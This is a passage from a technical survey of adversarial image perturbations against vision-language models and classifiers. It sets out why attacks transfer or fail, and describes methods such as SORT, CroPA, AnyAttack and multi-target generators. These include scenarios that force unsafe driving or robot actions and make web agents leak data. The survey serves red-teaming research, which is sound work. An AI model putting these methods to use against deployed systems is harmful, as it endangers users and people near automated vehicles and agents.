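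R is a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a system fits random noise. Each surrogate is given a random plus or minus sign, and R is large if, for almost every assignment of signs, some image has a high loss on the "plus" models and a low loss on the "minus" models. When R is large, fooling all the surrogates is weak evidence that an image will fool the next model. An attacker with full access to the known models needs this flexibility to get a different answer from each one, but it also weakens the guarantee that the attack will transfer.

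For simple feed-forward networks, Yao and colleagues show that R is at most proportional to 1/√T times the product of the sizes of the layers' weights. H_α compares the joint distribution of the surrogates' weights with the distribution they would have if they were independent, and equals 1 when the two match. If H_α grows exponentially as the attacker adds surrogates, its logarithm grows in proportion to T, which cancels the division by T, and the second term stops shrinking.

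The bound suggests using many varied surrogates, and simple ones where the attack overfits. Yao and colleagues note that variety and simplicity can conflict, because simple models may be less varied. They tested the theory by training 54 small classifiers and using up to 18 at a time to attack a larger one. Success rose with the number of surrogates, but the images were small and the experiments included no VLMs.

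They also split the average loss into two parts. For squared error, where y is the correct answer and f̄ the population's average prediction,

$$\mathbb{E}(f-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. More disagreement among models raises the loss, but the attack doesn't necessarily fool more of them. Suppose the correct answer is +1 and a classifier's answer is the sign of its prediction. If two models both predict −1, both are wrong and the average loss is 4. If they predict −3 and +1, the average loss is 8, although one model is still right.

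### Changes to the input and changes to the representation

The theory of ensembles treats all models as samples from one population. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* instead explains failed transfer by where in the model the attack acts. It starts with two linear models that compute the same function through different internal representations.

Let the first network turn an input x into a vector φ(x) with H entries and compute the output w · φ(x). The second network uses a different coordinate system, related to the first by an invertible matrix Q:

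$$\tilde\varphi(x) = Q^{-1}\varphi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w.$$

Its output is w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x), so the two networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore changes both outputs equally, and an attack in data space transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector r directly to the representation. The first output changes by w · r and the second by w̃ · r = w · Qr. The two changes are equal if Q leaves r unchanged, but they generally differ. For example, with w = (2, 0) and r = (1, 0), the first output rises by 2. If Q rotates vectors by 90 degrees, Qr is (0, 1) and the second output doesn't change. If Q rotates them by 180 degrees, the second output falls by 2.

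In high dimensions, a random rotation removes almost the whole effect. The most effective r of a given length points in the direction of w. The fraction of its effect that transfers is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, which behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H and a typical coordinate is about 1/√H in size. More precisely, the expected size is about

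$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For H = 4,096, the width of several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is 0.0125, or about 1.2% of the original effect. Half the time, the remaining effect pushes the output in the wrong direction. The probability that at least 10% of the effect remains, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

Real networks are not random rotations of one another. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can keep nearly the same coordinates, in which case Q is close to the identity and changes to the representation transfer. Separately trained networks may differ in the functions they compute as well as in their coordinates. The calculation shows only that two networks can agree on every input and still disagree after the same internal change.

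### Whether an image is input or representation

Applying this result to VLMs requires a disputed step. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that images affect the language model by changing its representation. A language model receives text as discrete tokens, but it receives an image as continuous vectors from a projector specific to that VLM. The paper argues that because these projectors are not aligned with one another, the same perturbation shifts the embeddings of different models in orthogonal directions and so fails to transfer.

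But the attacker changes pixels, which are ordinary input to the vision encoder. In the linear example, suppose the first VLM's projector outputs z and the second's outputs Q⁻¹z. If a perturbation changes z by Δz, the second projector's output changes by Q⁻¹Δz. The two changes may be at right angles, yet their effect on the answer is the same:

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\Delta z) = w\cdot\Delta z.$$

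Each language model takes input in its own projector's coordinates, so different coordinates alone can't prevent transfer. Transfer fails only if the VLMs also respond differently to the same altered pixels.

Attacks might fail to transfer to unknown models when they produce unusual embeddings. Training teaches different VLMs to give similar answers to ordinary photographs, but it barely constrains how they respond to embeddings that no ordinary photograph produces. A perturbation that triggers a harmful answer through such embeddings may depend on one language model's peculiarities, much like a direct change to that model's representation. Transfer is more likely if the perturbation makes the encoder's output resemble that of a real beach photograph, because every competent VLM has learned to describe beaches. If this explanation is right, the argument against transfer applies more to jailbreaks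 than to attacks that change what the picture appears to show.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* also reports that aligning the models' representations restores transfer. This fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't confirm it, because aligned models may also respond more similarly to pixels.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide transfer into two conditions instead of choosing between input and representation. The perturbation must change the output of the attacked model's vision encoder, and that change must then persist through the projector and language model and alter the answer.

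Their measurements suggest that both stages are uncertain. They compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each model, measuring overlap as shared patches divided by all patches in either set. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.11. The overlap was 0.16 between the encoder SigLIP and a large CLIP encoder, 0.10 between SigLIP and a smaller CLIP encoder, and 0.11 between the large CLIP encoder and LLaVA, which itself uses a CLIP encoder. This comparison shows which patches a model relies on, but doesn't directly measure its response to a perturbation.

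Other evidence suggests that both stages affect transfer. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) found notably higher targeted transfer between VLMs with similar vision encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, although these two models have more in common than their encoders. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their jailbreaks failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder, and they suspect that the connection between encoder and language model is critical.

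### Too many degrees of freedom

Schaeffer and colleagues also conjecture that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. They compare it with a text attack that optimises 20 tokens from a vocabulary of up to 160,000. That allows about 10¹⁰⁴ different texts. Their images have 512 by 512 pixels and three colour values per pixel, each with 256 possible levels:

$$256^{\,512\times512\times3} \approx 10^{1{,}894{,}000}.$$

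Even a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows about 10^968,000 images, because each colour value can still take up to 17 levels.

A few surrogates might do little to constrain this choice. Suppose that only one image in 10^1,000 jailbreaks a given VLM, and that success on one VLM is unrelated to success on another. Requiring success on eight VLMs then reduces the number of suitable images from 10^1,894,000 to 10^1,886,000. That still leaves a vast number, and a typical one is no more likely to jailbreak a ninth VLM than a random image is. This would fit Schaeffer and colleagues' observation that jailbreaking eight VLMs together took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. They suggest that reliable transfer may require extra constraints or regularisation (penalties that favour simpler solutions), because adding surrogates is unlikely to be enough on its own.

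The conjecture has the same weakness as the D/(2T) formula. Image classifiers also take inputs with more than 100,000 colour values, yet mistakes often transfer between them. The number of possible solutions matters less if models share vulnerabilities and the optimiser tends to find the shared ones. Similarly, large neural networks often generalise well despite having more weights than training examples. A large space makes overfitting possible, but how often it happens depends on the models, the optimiser and the attacker's goal.

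### Why a chosen output is harder to transfer

Different models give the correct answer in similar regions of image space because they learned to label the same kinds of photographs correctly. An untargeted attack that moves an image out of one model's correct region therefore often moves it out of another's. For a targeted attack to transfer, moving the image in the same direction must lead to the same wrong answer in both models, and training does less to make those directions match.

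*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), an earlier paper by a different Liu and Chen and their colleagues, compared how well untargeted and targeted attacks transfer between five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs. The researchers optimised each attack on one classifier and tried it on the others. Untargeted attacks fooled the other classifiers on 61% to 95% of the images, but targeted attacks produced the chosen label on only 0% to 4%. The typical change per colour value was about 23 steps out of 255, so the targeted attacks did not fail because the changes were too small.

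They then mapped the classifiers' answers around one photograph of an anemone fish, moving along the gradient of one classifier and along a random direction. The boundaries of the correct region were nearly the same for all five classifiers, but the labels beyond it differed, even among three versions of the same architecture. Each classifier produced at most 21 of its 1,000 labels on this plane, so most targets could not be reached by moving in those two directions. This is a single example, but *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) gives the same explanation for the difficulty of targeted transfer. It adds that models tend to agree on images from the same distribution. A perturbation that gives an image features typical of real beach photographs should therefore transfer better than one that only crosses a surrogate's boundary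 for "beach".

Ensembles can help an attacker find such shared features. When Liu and colleagues (2016) optimised against four of the classifiers, the fifth gave the target label on 11% to 46% of the images, though the changes were also larger, at about 30 steps. In one example, the four surrogates' target regions lined up closely, and the fifth classifier's smaller region had almost the same centre, so a perturbation near the middle could work on all five.

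The split into vulnerability and diversity shows the difference between the two goals in another way. In an untargeted attack, disagreement among models increases the loss that the attacker wants to maximise. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to minimise the loss against a target t, and the same disagreement works against this:

$$\mathbb{E}(f-t)^2 = (\bar f-t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

If the target is −1 and two models both predict −1, their average squared loss is 0. If they instead predict −3 and +1, the mean prediction is still −1, but the average loss is 4 and the second model's prediction has the wrong sign.

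For VLMs, the difficulty of transfer depends on how much of the answer the attacker specifies. Many sentences would satisfy the target "mention a beach", but an exact ten-token target requires the unknown model to produce every token correctly. If each token had an 80% chance of transferring, given that the previous ones had, the full sentence would transfer only 11% of the time. Requiring different outputs for different images makes joint success harder still, because every output must transfer.

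## Experiments with full access: one perturbation, several different outputs

Attackers with full access to a model can compute the gradient of the loss for every target output, so they don't need a perturbation that transfers from another model. Researchers first tried to produce several different outputs with one perturbation on image classifiers, where each output is a single label. Li and colleagues then tried this on VLMs, with words and sentences as outputs. Other researchers trained generators that make a new perturbation for each requested target, so no single perturbation has to work for several targets.

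### One image, a different label from each classifier

Kwon and colleagues altered each image to raise each classifier's probability for a different wrong label. Their 100% success rate came from MNIST, which has only ten labels. Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, tried a harder version with ImageNet's 1,000 labels and up to six public classifiers. Three were small networks with different designs, and three were DenseNets of different sizes.

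Their algorithm treats each classifier's scores as linear near the current image. Suppose classifier i prefers "lizard" and the attacker wants "bison". Let uᵢ be the direction, with length 1, in which "bison" gains on "lizard" fastest, and dᵢ the estimated distance to the boundary between the two labels. A perturbation r then has to satisfy one condition for each of the m classifiers:

$$u_i \cdot r \ge d_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

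With 150,528 colour values to adjust, some r satisfies all six conditions if the six directions are linearly independent. The linear estimate is accurate only near the image, so the algorithm takes a step of limited length, recalculates the directions and repeats.

Megyeri and colleagues looked for a small perturbation rather than setting a fixed budget. The attack succeeded in every case, with 52 to 74 test images for each group of classifiers. Even with all six classifiers, the average change per colour value was below 1% of the full range.

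Making each classifier output a different random label required larger changes and many more iterations than making them all output one shared label. However, the algorithm could choose the shared label from ten that the classifiers already rated as fairly plausible. When Megyeri and colleagues instead required all the classifiers to output the same very implausible label, the attack again needed larger changes. Much of the extra difficulty may therefore come from the implausible targets rather than from requiring different labels.

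An attacker may also want to fool one classifier without affecting another. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) did this for most images with two classifiers. The researchers then tested 25 of the altered images on a third classifier not used in the attack. Its average confidence in the correct label was 0.778, compared with 0.843 after an ordinary attack on one classifier. They had expected a selective attack to affect other models less. It may have affected the third classifier more because sparing a classifier takes a larger perturbation, but 25 images are too few to support a firm conclusion.

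### One perturbation, a different label for each image

Fort kept one classifier, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and varied the images, which were 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Each image received a random target from the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and the optimiser reduced the average cross-entropy over the batch. The attack fully succeeded on batches of up to about 160 images.

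Fort also varied the resolution by shrinking the pictures, adding a perturbation of the same size and enlarging the result for the classifier. More images reached their targets at higher resolutions, and Fort judged by eye from a graph that the number grew in proportion to the logarithm of the resolution. If so, doubling the resolution adds a fixed number of images, even though it gives the attacker four times as many colour values.

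Fort measured the size of the perturbations instead of limiting it, and describes the largest change per pixel as "still pretty large" compared with the common limit of 8/255, even at high resolution. We therefore can't tell from the result for 160 images how many images an attacker could control within that limit.

The attack worked as well on random noise as on photographs, so it evidently doesn't depend on what the pictures show. When Fort replaced the pictures with noise of the same average brightness and spread, a single perturbation still steered about a hundred samples to arbitrary labels.

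The attack also gives no control over new images. Fort assigned a target to each image at random, so two images of dogs in the batch could have unrelated targets, and no rule would determine the right target for a third. Fort did not test the perturbations on unseen images.

Two further experiments varied the classifier. In the first, a ResNet50 trained on randomly shuffled labels was easier to attack than one trained on the real labels. In the second, Fort trained ten small networks, averaged the scores of some or all of them, and attacked the average with a batch of 128 images. The more networks the average included, the fewer images the attack controlled.

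Fort also applied one perturbation, at one to five times its original strength, to a picture of an aeroplane and got five different labels, all chosen in advance. In another test, Fort optimised two perturbations together and added them to one picture in 288 different proportions. Plotted on a grid, the resulting labels spelled "AGI" and drew the outline of a tortoise. These patterns have no obvious use for an attacker, but they illustrate how many different labels can be produced by perturbing a single image.

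Controlling a model's output on unseen images requires a rule based on their content. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, 2020) presents a perturbation that moves images of one chosen category to one chosen label and has only a limited effect on other categories. Its effect depends on content, but it has only one target label. *One run to attack them all* (Custode and Iacca, 2021) uses a clonal selection algorithm, a search method inspired by the immune system, to find universal perturbations for several target labels in a single run. Each perturbation leads to one label, so the attacker has to decide which perturbation to add to each image.

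### Li and colleagues' attack on frame-by-frame decisions

Li and colleagues call their many-to-many perturbation a Semantic-Aware Universal Perturbation (SAUP). It also has to work on unseen images. In their scenario, a VLM controls a car or robot, choosing each action from the current camera image and a prompt, with no memory of earlier frames. OpenVLA, a model for controlling robots, works this way. An attacker who controls the model's output for each kind of scene could in principle steer the whole journey.

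The attacker has full access to the model and alters images digitally. For each kind of scene, the attacker collects example images and chooses a target output. The optimiser then searches for one perturbation that makes the model produce the matching target output for every example, and the attacker adds this perturbation to new images of the same kinds of scene.

The perturbation is either a visible border or four visible corner patches. The standard border is six pixels wide, and each patch measures 20 by 20 pixels. Colours in these areas can change by any amount, while the rest of the image stays the same. Li and colleagues count 7,056 altered pixels for the border and 1,600 for the corners. These figures imply an image 300 pixels on each side, so the border covers about 8% of the image and the corners just under 2%.

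The optimisation method, called SORT, combines two losses. Cross-entropy increases the probability of the correct target output for each image. The other loss compares this output with those meant for other scenes. For an image of category c, with target output t_c, and a rival output t_j, it is

$$\max\big(0,\; m - [P(t_c) - P(t_j)]\big),$$

averaged over the rivals. P is the model's confidence in an output, and m is the margin by which the correct output should lead. Suppose the image shows a street crossing and should produce "turn left", while roundabouts should produce "stop". If the model gives "turn left" a confidence of 0.5 and "stop" 0.4, the lead is 0.1. With a margin of 0.3, the loss is 0.2, and it falls to zero once the lead reaches 0.3. It therefore stops rewarding the optimiser for targets that are already well separated from their rivals.

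SORT also optimises the perturbation in normalised pixel space and converts it back to ordinary pixels at the end. Normalising means subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing by a standard deviation, which a VLM normally does before it processes an image. The published algorithm keeps the perturbation within the range of valid pixel values, but not the sum of the perturbation and the photograph. Some border pixels might therefore need clipping before an attacker could save the altered image as an ordinary file.

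Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target word for word and in the right order. This is much stricter than checking whether an answer mentions the target.

### Results on distinct categories

One set of tests used ImageNet categories, which are usually easy to tell apart. Each category had 50 images for the optimisation and 20 for testing, and its target was a single word. On the test images, the border's success rate against Qwen2.5-VL was 93% for two targets, 77% for three, 61% for four, 66% for five and 31% for nine. The increase from four targets to five is probably not meaningful, because the rates come from only 80 and 100 test images.

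The next table gives success on the images used in the optimisation, followed by success on test images.

| Targets | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 2 | 97% / 85% | 95% / 93% | 100% / 98% |
| Border, 4 | 97% / 64% | 93% / 61% | 100% / 81% |
| Border, 6 | 92% / 58% | 85% / 53% | 96% / 64% |
| Border, 8 | 75% / 41% | 55% / 26% | 96% / 61% |
| Corners, 2 | 90% / 88% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
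| Corners, 4 | 94% / 69% | 63% / 43% | 95% / 80% |
| Corners, 6 | 75% / 61% | 56% / 37% | 94% / 93% |
| Corners, 8 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 66% / 49% |

The results may vary somewhat between runs. Li and colleagues got 85% on test images in one experiment and 95% in another, both using LLaVA with two targets and the standard border.

With four or more targets, perturbations usually succeeded much less often on new images than on the images used to optimise them. With few training images, the gap could be large even for two targets. When Li and colleagues optimised the border on ten images per category, it succeeded against LLaVA on all the training images but only 10% of the test images. With 50 images per category, test success reached 95%.

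Widening the border from six pixels to eight also helped on LLaVA with four targets. Success on test images rose from 64% to 93%, while success on training images changed little, from 97% to 94%. Giving the attack more pixels to change therefore doesn't necessarily cause overfitting, at least when the test images go to the same model.

Li and colleagues attribute the drop in success with more targets to the perturbation's limited capacity. As evidence, they cite the corner patches, which failed completely on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL at eight targets. Larger patches partly restored the success rate. On LLaVA, patches of 40 by 40 pixels succeeded on 51% of test images.

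But limited capacity can't easily explain a success rate of exactly zero. With six targets, the small patches worked on 61% of LLaVA's test images. If the eight categories included those six, the same patches would still succeed on about 46% of all the images, even if they failed on both new categories. The optimiser probably missed perturbations clearly better than the one it found. Success also doesn't depend only on the number of altered pixels. On InternVL3 with six targets, the corners succeeded on 93% of test images and the border on 64%, though the corners have less than a quarter as many pixels.

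The attack can also force longer outputs. With two targets of ten words each, its success rate on test images averaged 83% across the three models. With 15 words, it was 78% on Qwen2.5-VL and 83% on InternVL3. If each word succeeded independently 93% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL's rate for single-word targets, a 15-word sentence would succeed only about 34% of the time. The failures must therefore be concentrated in some of the images. Li and colleagues suggest that once the model has produced the first wrong words, the rest of the sentence becomes easier to control. Longer outputs were harder to combine with many targets, and success averaged 54% with five targets of four words each.

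Most of these tests used the fixed prompt "Describe this image". In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues optimised the perturbation with 50 prompts and tested it with ten others. The average success rate was 84% on both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 but only 14% on LLaVA. Li and colleagues suspect that the two newer models are more vulnerable because their developers trained all the parts together, whereas LLaVA's vision encoder stayed fixed. This comparison can't confirm that explanation because the three models differ in many other ways.

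### Results on driving and robot videos

Li and colleagues built RIST, a dataset of similar scenes from real videos. It contains 15 driving videos with five situations each and 13 robot videos with two situations each. Each situation, such as a car passing through a junction or a robot arm picking up a cup, consists of ten similar frames. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to select an unsafe action as the target for each situation, such as "accelerate" at a red light.

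Li and colleagues optimised a separate perturbation for each video on half the frames of each situation and tested it on the other half. Average test success was 62% on the driving videos, with five targets, and 72% on the robot videos, with two. On the driving videos, InternVL3 gave the target output for every training frame but only 61% of the test frames. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the small number of training frames.

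The test frames come from the same situations in the same videos as the training frames, so the two sets may look very similar. An attacker who prepared a border from one drive would face a harder task on another day or road.

The recorded videos also leave out the effect of each decision on the next image. If a hijacked car turned left, its camera would show a different street from the one in the recording. The success rates are for individual frames and don't measure how often an attacker could control a whole sequence of decisions. The models in these tests were general-purpose VLMs, and no car or robot acted on their answers.

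Li and colleagues didn't test the perturbation on models whose weights they couldn't access, which they name as a limitation. They leave physical tests to future work because changes in lighting and motion blur could weaken a printed border. They suggest that a malicious web advertisement might be more practical, since an AI agent would receive it as a digital image. In this scenario, which they didn't test, the advertisement's border could make the agent upload private data on one screen and press "submit" on the next.

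### Which parts of the method mattered

Li and colleagues compared SORT with versions missing one part and with an older method for forcing a single chosen output. The table gives success on test images with the border and five targets.

| Method | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 11% | 3% | 76% |
| SORT without normalised space | 43% | 0% | 73% |
| SORT without the margin loss | 57% | 57% | 76% |
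| Full SORT | 63% | 66% | 80% |

Normalised space made the largest difference. Removing it reduced success by an average of 49.5 percentage points across all three models, both shapes, and two and five targets. The margin loss helped less, adding between 1 and 9 points with five targets and making little difference overall with two.

Li and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that normalised space is "a necessary condition" for the attack. On InternVL3, the older method almost matched full SORT with the border and slightly outperformed it with corner patches and five targets, at 84% against 82%.

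Switching to normalised space mainly changes the size of each step and doesn't give the optimiser any new perturbations to find. If a colour channel's standard deviation is 0.25, a step of 0.01 in normalised units changes the pixel by only 0.0025. A smaller step in ordinary pixel space might therefore have much the same effect.

Some of the older method's failures also suggest unstable optimisation. With corner patches on LLaVA, it succeeded on 3% of test images for two targets but 47% for five, although five targets should be harder. A low success rate in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that no suitable perturbation exists.

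### Generators that make a new perturbation for each target

Multi-target generators offer another way to get different outputs from different images. The attacker trains a network G with the objective

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\ \ell\big(f(x + G_\theta(x,t)),\,t\big), \qquad \|G_\theta(x,t)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where f is the attacked model, t the requested target and θ the generator's weights. At each training step, the generator receives an image and a randomly chosen target and produces a perturbation. The attacked model, whose own weights stay fixed, processes the result. The loss then determines how to change the generator's weights.

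This avoids gradient conflict within a single perturbation, because the generator can return a different value for the same pixel when the target changes. The conflict moves to the generator's weights, which all the targets share, but a network has many more weights than an image has colour values, and it can use them differently for each target.

The attacker must choose a target and alter each image accordingly. This works for someone who uploads pictures to a website, but not for a fixed border that has to produce "turn left" at one junction and "stop" at the next.

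MAN, the early generator by Han and colleagues, was also trained to keep the altered image close to the original. One network covered all 1,000 ImageNet categories after 280,000 training iterations, whereas training a separate network for each category would have taken 120 million in total. In a test on 50,000 image-target pairs, the classifier MAN was trained against gave the requested label more than 98% of the time.

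MAN's perturbations transferred much less reliably. A version trained against the classifier VGG16 produced the requested label 67% of the time on the closely related VGG19, but only 2.5% of the time on ResNet-152. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weak transfer to the large number of targets in one network. It describes a later method, C-GSP, that divides the categories into groups and trains a generator for each group.

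Competition between targets can sometimes help. Han and colleagues trained single-target and multi-target generators for the same number of iterations on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. When they transferred the perturbations from a ResNet to VGG16, the single-target ones succeeded 58.7% of the time and the multi-target ones 67.7%. They suggest that competition pushes the network towards more general features.

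Single-target networks transferred better in the *Dual-Flow* experiments, but they had also received more training. Chen and colleagues took their finished multi-target generator and trained it further on one category. The single-target version of the older method, CGNC, also started from a trained multi-target network. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional training.

CGNC, a generator designed by Fang and colleagues, receives its target as CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a husky", which carries information about what the target means. Earlier generators received the target as a category number or as a list of zeros with a single one, and in such a list "wolf" is no more similar to "husky" than to "teapot". Trained against ResNet-152, CGNC succeeded 86% of the time on a different classifier, DenseNet-121, compared with 64% for C-GSP.

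Fang and colleagues argue that CGNC learns what the target category generally looks like, not just one classifier's decision boundary. To check this, they amplified the perturbations and fed them, without any photograph, to three other classifiers. The classifiers' average confidence in the target category was higher for CGNC's perturbations than for C-GSP's.

### Generators for vision-language models

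*AnyAttack*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses target images instead of categories, so its training needs no labels. In pre-training, the researchers add each perturbation to five unrelated photographs. The loss trains the generator to make CLIP place each altered photograph closer to its own target than to the other targets in the batch.

The researchers pre-trained the generator for 520,000 steps on three high-end graphics processors, using LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. At 1,800 images per step, the generator went through the collection more than twice, about 936 million images in total. The researchers then trained it further on smaller datasets, with two additional surrogate models. The finished generator makes a perturbation in one forward pass, without a new optimisation for each image. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

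In one test, a CLIP model that hadn't served as a surrogate ranked a set of captions by how closely they matched each altered image. With *AnyAttack*, the closest caption belonged to the target image 14.8% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the best older attack. At least one of the ten closest captions belonged to the target image 48% of the time.

When the task was to judge whether a sentence matched the altered picture, *AnyAttack* succeeded 44.8% of the time and the best older method 24.8%. Without the additional surrogates, *AnyAttack* succeeded only 17.5% of the time, so its lead on this task depended on them and not on pre-training alone. Pre-training mattered in the caption search, where a generator trained from scratch did much worse.

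The attack rarely gave full control over an answer. Descriptions of the altered images by the VLM InstructBLIP scored 20.3 on CIDEr, which here measures how closely they match human-written captions for the target image. The best older attack scored 11.8. Good captioning models commonly score above 100 on unaltered photographs from the same dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on commercial models. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the target text relevant to the altered image in 31% of 100 cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 38%. These figures include answers of "partially relevant", so the test is far looser than requiring a model to reproduce the target word for word. Still, the weakest older attacks scored between 0% and 2%, so the models didn't accept just any combination of image and text.

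Chen and colleagues returned to classifiers with *Dual-Flow*. It builds its generator from Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures by turning noise into an image in small steps. The unmodified model first moves the photograph a quarter of the way towards noise. A modified copy then moves it back in six steps, guided by the target category. The result keeps the photograph's layout and colours but looks more like the target. Finally, the method clips every colour value to within 16 levels of its value in the original photograph.

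During training, the method estimates the finished image after each reverse step, clips it to the perturbation budget and calculates the classifier's loss. Changes beyond the budget don't improve the loss, so the generator learns changes that remain after clipping. Training took 50,000 steps with eight images each, and the tests covered eight target categories, compared with 1,000 for MAN.

*Dual-Flow* transferred considerably better than CGNC but was slightly weaker on Inception-v3, the classifier used for training, where it succeeded 90% of the time compared with 96% for CGNC. Logit, an older method that optimises a separate perturbation for each image, produced the target label 99.6% of the time on Inception-v3 but averaged only 3.2% on six other classifiers.

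## Experiments with full access: one perturbation across prompts, images and tasks

A perturbation that always produces the same output has to work across different questions, photographs and tasks, but it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of image from another.

### Training against prompts that resist

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, kept the image fixed and varied the prompt. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they tried to make three VLMs (Flamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP) answer "unknown" whatever the user asked, and counted only exact matches as successes. They used four kinds of prompts: questions that suit any image, questions about the specific image, requests for a one-word label and requests for a caption.

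Perturbations optimised with a single prompt rarely worked with other prompts. They produced "unknown" in 22% of tests on Flamingo. Optimising over ten prompts raised this to 62%, but using 100 prompts gave no further improvement.

Luo and colleagues' own method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), makes the training prompts harder instead of more numerous. It shifts a prompt's embeddings by amounts that correspond to no real word. If q stands for the prompt's embeddings, η for the shift and t for the target output, the objective is

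$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \max_{\eta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta,\; q+\eta),\; t\big).$$

At each step, the attacker picks one of the training prompts at random, runs it through the model with the altered image and computes the loss against "unknown". The attacker then changes the image with an ordinary PGD step to lower the loss. After every few image steps, the attacker also shifts the prompt's embeddings in the direction that raises the loss. These shifts accumulate, so each time a prompt comes up, the attacker optimizes the image against a more resistant version of it. At the end, the attacker discards the shifted prompts, and Luo and colleagues test the image with ordinary ones.

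Suppose one perturbation has a loss of 0.1 with a prompt's exact embeddings but 2.0 with slightly shifted ones, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.5. Ordinary optimisation would select the first, but CroPA would select the second because its worst-case loss is lower. The second is more likely to still work when the prompt is reworded.

The table gives average success on Flamingo.

| Prompts used in the optimisation | Fixed prompts | CroPA |
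|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 44% |
| 5 | 56% | 70% |
| 10 | 62% | 74% |
| 50 | 57% | 75% |
| 100 | 60% | 77% |

CroPA with five prompts did better than ordinary optimisation with 100. On BLIP-2, five prompts gave 82% with CroPA and 58% without it.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the shifted prompts cover regions of the embedding space that real prompts don't reach. When they replaced each shifted embedding with the nearest word, they got the original prompt back, so the shifts had no equivalent in words. In a two-dimensional plot, the shifted prompts also covered a wider area than a second set of real prompts. But such plots distort distances, so the success rates are better evidence.

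Changing the prompts too quickly can stop the optimisation from converging. Luo and colleagues found this with the largest prompt step size they tried, in a variant that updated the image and the prompt together at every step. The second largest step size gave the highest success rate, though not the lowest training loss, so a low loss on the training prompts doesn't reliably predict success on new ones.

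The averages also combine very different success rates for different kinds of prompt. With ten training prompts, CroPA succeeded on Flamingo for 98% of questions about the particular picture, 92% of general questions, 70% of labelling requests and 34% of captioning requests. An attacker who needed the model to answer "unknown" to one prompt of each kind would succeed at most 34% of the time. On BLIP-2 with five training prompts, however, all four rates were between 80% and 84%.

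The attack's success also depends on the target text. On Flamingo, CroPA forced the answer "metaphor" 87% of the time and "not sure" 55% of the time, even though "not sure" is a much more natural reply to a question about a picture.

### What the replication found

*Revisiting CroPA* repeated these experiments and found similar success rates on Flamingo: 29% for one fixed prompt, 61% for ten and 77% for CroPA. The two studies' results differed more when the context changed. Flamingo can receive example images before the one it has to describe, and neither study included any when optimising the perturbation. When Luo and colleagues added two examples at test time, CroPA's average success fell from 74% to 70%. In the replication, it fell from 77% to 66%, and success on captioning requests dropped from 42% to 3%. CroPA's success across wordings therefore seems well established, but it is less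 certain to hold when the context changes.

The replication also improved the attack with a better starting point. An image generator first makes a picture of the target text, and the attacker moves the photograph's embedding towards the generated picture's before CroPA begins. This takes 20 to 25 seconds per image. Average success on BLIP-2 rose from 80% to 92%, with the largest gain on captioning.

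Some of that gain is doubtful. For two of the five target texts, the published success rates for ordinary CroPA on BLIP-2 match those on Flamingo to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. On the other three targets, the average success rate rose from 84% to 91%.

A second improvement adds a loss that makes the vision encoder's value vectors, which carry the information that patches pass to one another through attention, resemble those of a picture of the target. For the target "bomb" on BLIP-2, this raised success from 84% to 97%. Both improvements give the perturbation some of the target's visual content, so the attack depends less on how the language model handles a particular prompt.

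### One perturbation for many images

CroPA computes a new perturbation for every image, and the replication took more than six hours on one GPU for 50 images. A universal perturbation would avoid repeating this computation for each image. To train one, the attacker adds the same δ to a batch of images, averages their losses and updates δ with the gradient of that average. The attacker then repeats this with new images, starting from the updated δ.

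Averaging removes much of what makes an ordinary perturbation effective. Suppose the gradient for image i is

$$g_i = c + s_i,$$

where c is the same for every image and sᵢ depends on the details of that image. Let c have length 1 and each sᵢ length 3, with all of them at right angles to one another. The average over n images is c plus a remainder whose squared length is 9/n. A small step of fixed length against this average lowers the loss in proportion to

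$$\sqrt{1+\tfrac{9}{n}}\ \text{ on an image in the batch,} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9/n}}\ \text{ on a new image.}$$

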